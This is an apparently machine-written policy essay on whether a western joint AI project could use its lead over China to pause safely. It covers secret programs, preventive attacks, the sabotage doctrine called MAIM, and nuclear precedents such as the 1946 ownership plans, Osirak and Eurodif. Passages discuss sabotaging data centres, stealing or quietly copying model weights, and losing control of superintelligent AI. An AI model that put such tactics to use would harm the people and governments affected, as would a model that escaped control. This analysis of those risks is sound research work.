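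The same disagreement arose in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the top American models. Developers can choose benchmarks that make their models look good. The government testers had no product to sell, but they work for governments that want to stay ahead, and CAISI had already found Chinese models weak in hacking, among other subjects.

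Other estimates put China almost level with the United States. Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was about 3% in October, down from 9% in May. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two to three months behind.

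Stanford's figure for March is less than a third of Bloomberg's for May, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. A small percentage gap can also mean a long delay. In early 2026, a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index, or about 5% of the leader's score, corresponded to a lag of four months.

Most of the independent tests that measure the gap in months suggest it is seven or eight, and I would give them more weight than a developer's own benchmarks or one professor's judgement.

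All of these estimates cover released models, and American companies use stronger ones internally, so the real lead may be longer. A project that overestimated its lead could pause for too long and lose it. Underestimating the lead could make the project rush unnecessarily, as the United States did in the late 1950s to close a missile gap that did not exist.

### Chips, and models that anyone can download

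China is further behind in compute than in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as many, though it labels that figure speculative. But K2.5 scored 148 on the capability index, only two points below GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Better methods, copying or both had made up for most of the difference in compute.

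Private investment is similarly lopsided, with $286 billion going into American AI and $12 billion into Chinese AI, according to the Stanford figures in The Next Web, though these totals leave out state funding. China has also built a lot of computing capacity that it cannot fully use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often run different software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each kind of chip.

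Merging a few companies would leave many chips and developers outside the project. The five largest developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong developers in China alone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, although few of them could have paid for frontier training.

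Smaller outsiders can start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an analysis from October 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the best open-weight model and the most capable Chinese one.

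A joint project that paused for a year would gain less safety than it expected if other developers kept releasing open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Downloading a model brings an outsider only up to that model's level, though, and improving on it still takes researchers and chips.

### Whether pooling would lengthen the lead

Forethought argues that the size of the American lead largely determines how hard the United States has to race. Pooling western compute would speed up American development at first, but the longer lead would then let the project slow down when the danger was greatest.

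In Gan's takeoff model, merging three equal labs shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 12.5. As a rough illustration, suppose a Chinese lab similar to one of the three starts seven months later and finishes in month 25. The merger would increase the lead over that lab from seven months to about 12.5, so the project could pause for about a year and still finish first.

Forethought counters its own argument by noting that China might merge its developers too. If three equal Chinese labs merged at the start of their own takeoff, they would finish in month 19.5. The lead would return to seven months, and both countries would finish five and a half months sooner. If China merged six equal labs instead of three, it would finish before month 17 and the lead would shrink to about four months. A country whose compute is spread over more developers has more to gain from combining it.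 The example favors China by giving its labs as much compute as American ones, but it shows how a western merger could leave the West with a shorter lead than before.

China might not respond this way. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and mainly wanted to use AI throughout the economy. Some Chinese companies sound more ambitious. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though his impression is that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than superintelligence. An American government project to build AGI might persuade the Chinese government to take both more seriously.

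A merger would also change the risk of model theft. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and would probably get more government help, but it would be a more valuable target, and spies might start trying to steal from it sooner. Forethought suggests that better security would protect the models more from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

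Forethought also points out that leaders who justified a merger by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to use a longer lead to pause.

### When a long lead makes an outsider more reckless

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model suggests that a long lead can also make a hostile race more dangerous. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which a state weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race.

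Whether a laggard rushes can depend on how bad it considers defeat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 5% chance of winning if it is careful and a 30% chance if it rushes, but half of the rushed wins end in disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the laggard considers defeat as bad as a disaster, being careful has an expected value of 0.05 and rushing has one of 0.15, so it rushes. If it considers defeat only 30% as bad, defeat is worth 0.7. The expected values are then about 0.72 for being careful and 0.64 for rushing, so it stays careful.

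If the same hostile rival is instead level with the leader, being careful gives it a 50% chance of winning. Rushing raises its chance of finishing first to 65%, but half of those wins again end in disaster. Rushing is therefore worth about 0.33, compared with 0.50 for being careful, so even a hostile rival stays careful.

Fernández Domingos and Han found only a small and uncertain tendency for people to take more risks when behind, but their volunteers had no reason to fear the winner. If a project excluded China, Chinese developers who fell behind could have reason to fear it. Limits on chips might therefore let the project pause for longer while making Chinese developers less careful. The project could offset some of this by making defeat less frightening, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits.

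### Secret programs

An undetected outside program is harder to plan for because the project cannot measure its lead over that program. The compute such a program would need depends on its goal. An H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about three months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, and 1,000 would take more than five years.

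*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach the 10^24 limit, while a thousand could reach it in about a month.

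These limits would become less effective as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would match one that needed about 8 × 10^25 operations at the start, which is more than GPT-5's estimated training compute. They would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and that a different approach to AI could need far less compute and make the limits useless.

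Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, inspections, chip sales records and whistleblowers to find secret programs. Large programs are easier to find because they need scarce chips and experts. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. A joint project would employ many of them, so other members might notice if one country's experts began to disappear.

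Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what superintelligence could do. They say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work, and they don't estimate the probability of detection in their main argument.

How soon other countries detect a secret program matters as much as whether they detect it. Suppose that the program needs two years and that other countries have a 5% chance of discovering it each month. They would have a 71% chance of finding it before it finished, but only a 60% chance of finding it with at least six months left to respond. To have a 95% chance of finding it that early, they would need a 15% chance of discovery each month. If a joint project could not be that confident, it would have to treat a secret rival as a real possibility when deciding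 how long to pause.

A member could also break the rules openly. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing chips, and they accept that a country that left the agreement might therefore advance quickly. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time such a country would need to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

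### How much pressure each membership leaves

| Members | Nearest known outsider | Approximate lead | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | Chinese companies | 7 months | China, allied countries' developers, secret programs |
| American companies and allied states | Chinese companies | 7 months, or longer if chip limits hold | China, secret programs |
| A project that includes China | Developers in other countries | Perhaps 2 years | Third countries, members' secret programs |

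If allied states joined a group of American companies, the nearest rival would still be China. The main advantage of including them is control over the supply of chips, which would let the project slow China more effectively than American companies could by themselves.

A joint project could pause for much longer if it included China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to catch up, even without worldwide enforcement.

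Interpolating between Gan's baseline results suggests that a seven-month delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to a little under 60%, and a two-year delay to about 25%. These figures assume that the project uses the whole lead, that safety research works as well as Gan supposes, and that the outsiders add no risk of their own.

However, including China would bring the most serious rivalry into the project. The United States and China would each suspect the other of holding back chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues expect this suspicion, and would let each country verify the other's compliance independently. They propose a halt rather than a joint project, but one condition they suggest for lifting the halt is a globally monitored development project, so they would build trust before starting shared AI development.

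The AI Futures Project also thinks that an agreement with China is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The group recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It calls its own version of that deal Plan A and the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, developing AI as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

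In the group's forecasts, a modest pause could use up much of a lead or very little of it, depending on which work stops. Amodei has suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Chinese companies did not also wait, the delay would use up at least half of a seven-month lead. By contrast, delaying the start of one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

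Amodei opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Plan B would not let China win either, but Amodei and Lifland differ on how much time safety needs. A longer lead might provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, however, no western project could wait long enough by itself.

They also disagree about what to risk for a deal. If the United States paused for four months while it negotiated and the talks failed, a seven-month lead would fall to about three months. Risking that loss would make the pause a convincing signal, but a government that thought China would never agree would see the pause as a waste.

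*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for a deal, arguing that the two countries face a trust dilemma in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. This resembles the middle range of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can pace themselves if they can see each other's progress. The argument depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous to whoever builds it. A government that expected to control the technology would still have a reason to cheat.

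Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The US Treasury secretary said that they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of the meeting is short and adds little.

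Three days before the summit, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Still, it makes it harder to argue that nobody in authority in Beijing takes the danger seriously. But guardrails on military decisions would not slow either country's research, so for now a Western project would still have to plan its pauses around a lead of a few months.

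## Whether shared ownership would deter a preventive attack

An outsider that expected to lose the race might attack the joint project before it won, by hacking its computers, sabotaging its power supply or bombing its data centres. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Supporters of a joint project hope that a share in the result would give rival governments a reason not to attack.

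### Why a promise to share may not be enough

War is hard to explain if both sides are rational, because fighting destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two countries disagree over a prize worth 1. If they fought, the weaker country would win 0.40 of it on average and the stronger one 0.60. The war would cost each side 0.10, leaving them with 0.30 and 0.50. Any peaceful deal that gave the weaker country between 0.30 and 0.50 would therefore be better for both.

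*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may bluff about their strength, or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both to superintelligence and puts more weight on the second, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

A rising country could try to buy off a declining one, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this fails if power shifts far and fast enough. The rising country can hand over everything it has today. Later, it will concede only what the other country is still strong enough to demand. In a simple version of this argument, the declining country attacks if

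strength now − cost of war > (1 − d) + d × (strength later − cost of war),

where strength is the share it would win by fighting, and d is how much of the total value lies in the future. Say that d is 0.9. If the country's strength will fall only from 0.40 to 0.35, the right-hand side is 0.325, which is more than the 0.30 it would get from war, so a deal is possible. If its strength will fall to almost nothing, it will have no threat left to make, and the right-hand side is only 0.10. It does better to attack, even if its rival offers it everything in the meantime. An intelligence explosion could cause a shift of this second kind.

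### How far a rival would have to trust the project

A joint project is meant to replace what the declining country could extract by threats with a share that it owns. If a broken promise would leave the country with nothing, it should hold back when

share × chance that the promise is kept > value of an attack − cost of an attack.

Suppose an attack would preserve the country's present position, worth 0.40, at a cost of 0.10, and the project offers it a share of 0.35. The country must then believe that the chance of receiving its share is at least 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The necessary level of trust changes a great deal with the circumstances:

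| Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| The share is 0.50 | 60% |
| An attack costs 0.20 | 57% |
| The country sees a 50% chance that the project will gain decisive power | 57% |
| It sees less than a 25% chance of this | None |
| The share is 0.25 | No amount is enough |

The rows about decisive power assume that the country keeps its present 0.40 if the project turns out not to shift the balance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about the United States. Its rivals may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that America will get it first, or that America would use it to threaten their survival. They may also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs reduces the reassurance they need.

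A rival that is promised a larger share needs to trust the project's host less, but the host also has more to gain by breaking its promise. Most of the usual ways to show good faith are weak evidence. A government could spend heavily to show it is peaceful, but Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to dominate its rivals would gladly spend as much to avoid an attack. The host might also care little about its reputation once it no longer needed other countries. Even if it made the promise honestly, the next election might bring in a government that breaks it.

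### Sabotage as the expected response to a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They mention a "CERN for AI" as one way to create a monopoly but don't analyse whether other states would sabotage it.

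*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory against critics. It argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, laboratory security is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. It says the clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully autonomous AI research, and suggests that governments could make the standoff safer by telling each other what they would not tolerate, trying mild sabotage before harsher measures, and allowing inspections.

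Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country that gives in loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined racer towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on defences. Even if the objection is right, an attack is no less likely, because rivals whose threats fail to stop the racer have to carry them out or back down.

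Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous AI research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, a frightened government would have to strike before the research began, when it would be least sure that the danger was real.

Nuclear deterrence gives some idea of why an AI race might be less stable. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

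(cost of the attack + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success.

Suppose an attacker loses 1 by striking and another 100 if the strike fails and the target retaliates. A strike with a 90% chance of success is then worthwhile only if success is worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, success must be worth more than 910. A country that expects retaliation therefore waits, and survives by waiting. In the paper's model of an AGI race, however, waiting is dangerous because the winner dominates everyone else and the loser cannot strike back. The loser also suffers if the winner fails to control its AI.

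Powell's argument then depends on whether AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. If so, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would keep enough strength to bargain with, and the rapid collapse that Powell describes would not happen. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over ostensibly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion could make a government more willing to fight.

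Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers one researcher's rough guesses about the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and America does not back down, which could mean nuclear war.

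### Holding back together or building together

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumption used to justify racing also makes racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military power, a rival that understood this would have good reason to attack before anyone finished building it. A racing country could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought they might win. If they did not understand the stakes, the country would have nobody to race. A project this large would be unlikely to stay hidden. If rivals thought they might win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

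Better security would not solve the problem. If rivals can no longer keep up by stealing the project's work, they may see an attack as their only option. *The Manhattan Trap* also cites a war game in which players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although players in a war game do not risk the destruction of a real war.

People who favour racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with payoffs of 3 each if both countries hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0. But if racing alone brings a serious risk of war or of losing control of the AI, it may be worth less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back.

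*The Manhattan Trap* assigns each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance, or about 11%, that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the paper argues that governments could reach an agreement without perfect inspections.

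That argument supports a mutual halt better than it supports a joint project. Under a halt, nobody gains decisive power, and each country can keep checking that the other has not started building. A joint project would build the technology, so its members would have to trust one another after the technology was finished, when the incentive to cheat would be greatest.

### Members with a stake and outsiders without one

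A joint project could weaken a member's motive to attack, because the member would be damaging something it partly owned, perhaps at sites where its own citizens worked. The member would also know more about the project and have less need to guess about it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that sudden shifts in power usually come from a decision to build weapons. If rivals can see the work and would attack over it, a government has reason not to begin. War becomes most likely when rivals have to guess, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist.

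The project could give countries outside it more reason to attack. Chips and researchers from many countries would give it a longer lead, which would mean a larger shift in power when it succeeded. In the example above, China would prefer to attack if the project offered it a share of 0.15, even if it trusted the offer completely. To deter an attack, the cheap access and promises of sovereignty in MacAskill's design would therefore have to be worth a great deal to the countries that received them.

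If China joined the project, the main risk of a preventive attack would come from Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, so a project that reassured every other government would still face a serious threat.

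Joint ownership could also deter outsiders by giving the project more defenders. A missile strike on data centres in five countries might bring all five into a war. In the example, an attack that cost the outsider 0.40 or more would never be worthwhile, whatever share it received. But this deterrent would work much better against missiles than against an untraceable cyberattack. The project would also have to spread out its facilities, since a single site would be a far more tempting target.

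### The 1946 plans for international ownership

The best-known attempt to remove the motive for an arms race through shared ownership began with the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, a US government study that Oppenheimer helped to write. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all plants that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence.

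The report argued that inspection would not be enough. If countries could own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended to do with the uranium. Giving the authority sole ownership would make any national plant a violation, whatever its purpose. Several modern proposals for banning frontier AI outside a joint project use the same reasoning.

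The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no power had a large advantage. A government could still seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would know at once, and its rivals would have plants too. It would also need time to produce enough material for a bomb, so the seizure would serve as a warning.

The other owners would probably have less warning if a government seized a shared data centre than if it seized a shared enrichment plant. After seizing the plant, the government would still have to build a weapon, but it might find a finished model already running in the data centre. Copying the model could take only hours, and the other owners might not notice. Spreading the data centres across countries would still help, because it would stop any one country from taking most of the chips needed to use the model widely.

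Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones first, then set up detailed controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

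Each side wanted the other to make concessions first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its program while America still had the bomb and, as the Soviets saw it, controlled most of the votes. The Soviet plan required America to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

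The talks may have had little chance anyway, because Stalin was already urgently pursuing a bomb and the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other on almost everything else. Their failure did not lead to a preventive war. Some people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but the United States did not attack before the first Soviet test in 1949. It had few bombs in the early years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The likely losses from an attack seem to have protected the Soviet program even though the two countries had no shared stake in it.

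### Strikes on China and Iraq

American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how President Kennedy told his envoy in 1963 to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent a Chinese bomb, or accept American action to do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month.

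A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of a strike, which might only delay the program. American officials held back for these reasons, even though China had offered the United States no stake in the program. If a government today believed that AI would merely improve a rival's economy and army, it might reason the same way.

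Israel made the opposite decision about Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it began operating. Israel's leaders believed Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb, and Israel is so small that a few bombs could have destroyed it. Iraq could do little to retaliate.

France had money, reputation and staff invested at Osirak, but Israel, which had no stake in the reactor, bombed it anyway. The Israelis chose a Sunday, when they expected the foreign workers to be away, but the bombing still killed a French technician and ten Iraqis. The foreigners' presence influenced the timing of the attack but did not deter it. A multinational staff would not necessarily deter an attack on an AI project either.

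The raid may also have made Iraq more dangerous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret program to make nuclear weapons by other methods. A country that lost its data centres in an attack might likewise rebuild them where nobody could inspect them.

These cases are few, and nuclear weapons differ from AI in an important way. After 1945, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. That uncertainty may prevent an attack for now, but it could disappear quickly if AI systems began to make obvious military breakthroughs.

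### Iran's share in Eurodif

Owning part of a project does not guarantee access to what it makes. In 1975 Iran, then under the shah, acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company building a plant in France to enrich uranium for several European countries. Iran also lent about $1 billion for construction and was entitled to 10% of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back its nuclear plans, stopped its payments and asked for its money back. Iran and France argued over the loan until 1991. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium. When it asked for some, France refused, arguing that the contract had lapsed.

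France had some excuse, since Iran had stopped paying. But the case shows that an owner can lose the benefit of its share when governments change. Iran bought its share when relations with France were good, and a different Iranian government tried to use it after they had broken down. The plant was in France, so Iran could complain and sue but could not take the uranium.

Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason for enriching uranium at home. In 2025, American negotiators suggested a regional consortium that would supply Iran with fuel. The plant's location still mattered more than its ownership, and Iran insisted on enriching uranium on its own territory. The two sides had not settled the question when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

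### What would make a stake believable

An AI project could give its members physical control over something valuable. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that a country with very powerful AI might take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. The host could seize the chips even if the United States kept its promises.

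Giving each member a full copy of the models would better protect it from being shut out, as Iran was. The split weights in MacAskill's design would not do this, because a cheated member could not run the model with only its part. But a member with a full copy could also remove the safeguards, secretly train a stronger version or have the copy stolen. Sharing helped spread uranium enrichment technology through Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded together. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its bomb program.

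A veto over training and deployment would give members influence before power shifted, but it works only while the country hosting the computers obeys the rules. It would be more effective if members could also cut electricity to the computers or withhold part of the encrypted weights. In 1946, the Soviet Union valued its veto for protection, while the Americans feared that a violator would use a veto to escape punishment. A member of an AI project could similarly block training on safety grounds while its own secret program caught up.

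A member that can leave has less to fear from a broken promise. If a cheated member could leave with its chips, researchers and some of the technology, and this were worth 0.20, the trust it needs to refrain from attacking in the original example would fall from 86% to 67%. If leaving were worth 0.30, it would need no trust, because it would have nothing to gain from attacking. But then every member would own enough to start a serious project of its own, and a quarrel could set off the race between near-equals that is so dangerous in the Armstrong model.

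A long notice period would reduce this danger. The project could require any member that wanted to leave to give a year's notice and keep its chips under inspection during that year. That would restore some of the warning the 1946 plan relied on and give the other members time to negotiate. It would not stop a government that had already decided to seize the data centres on its territory, so the other members would still want their own chips and defences.
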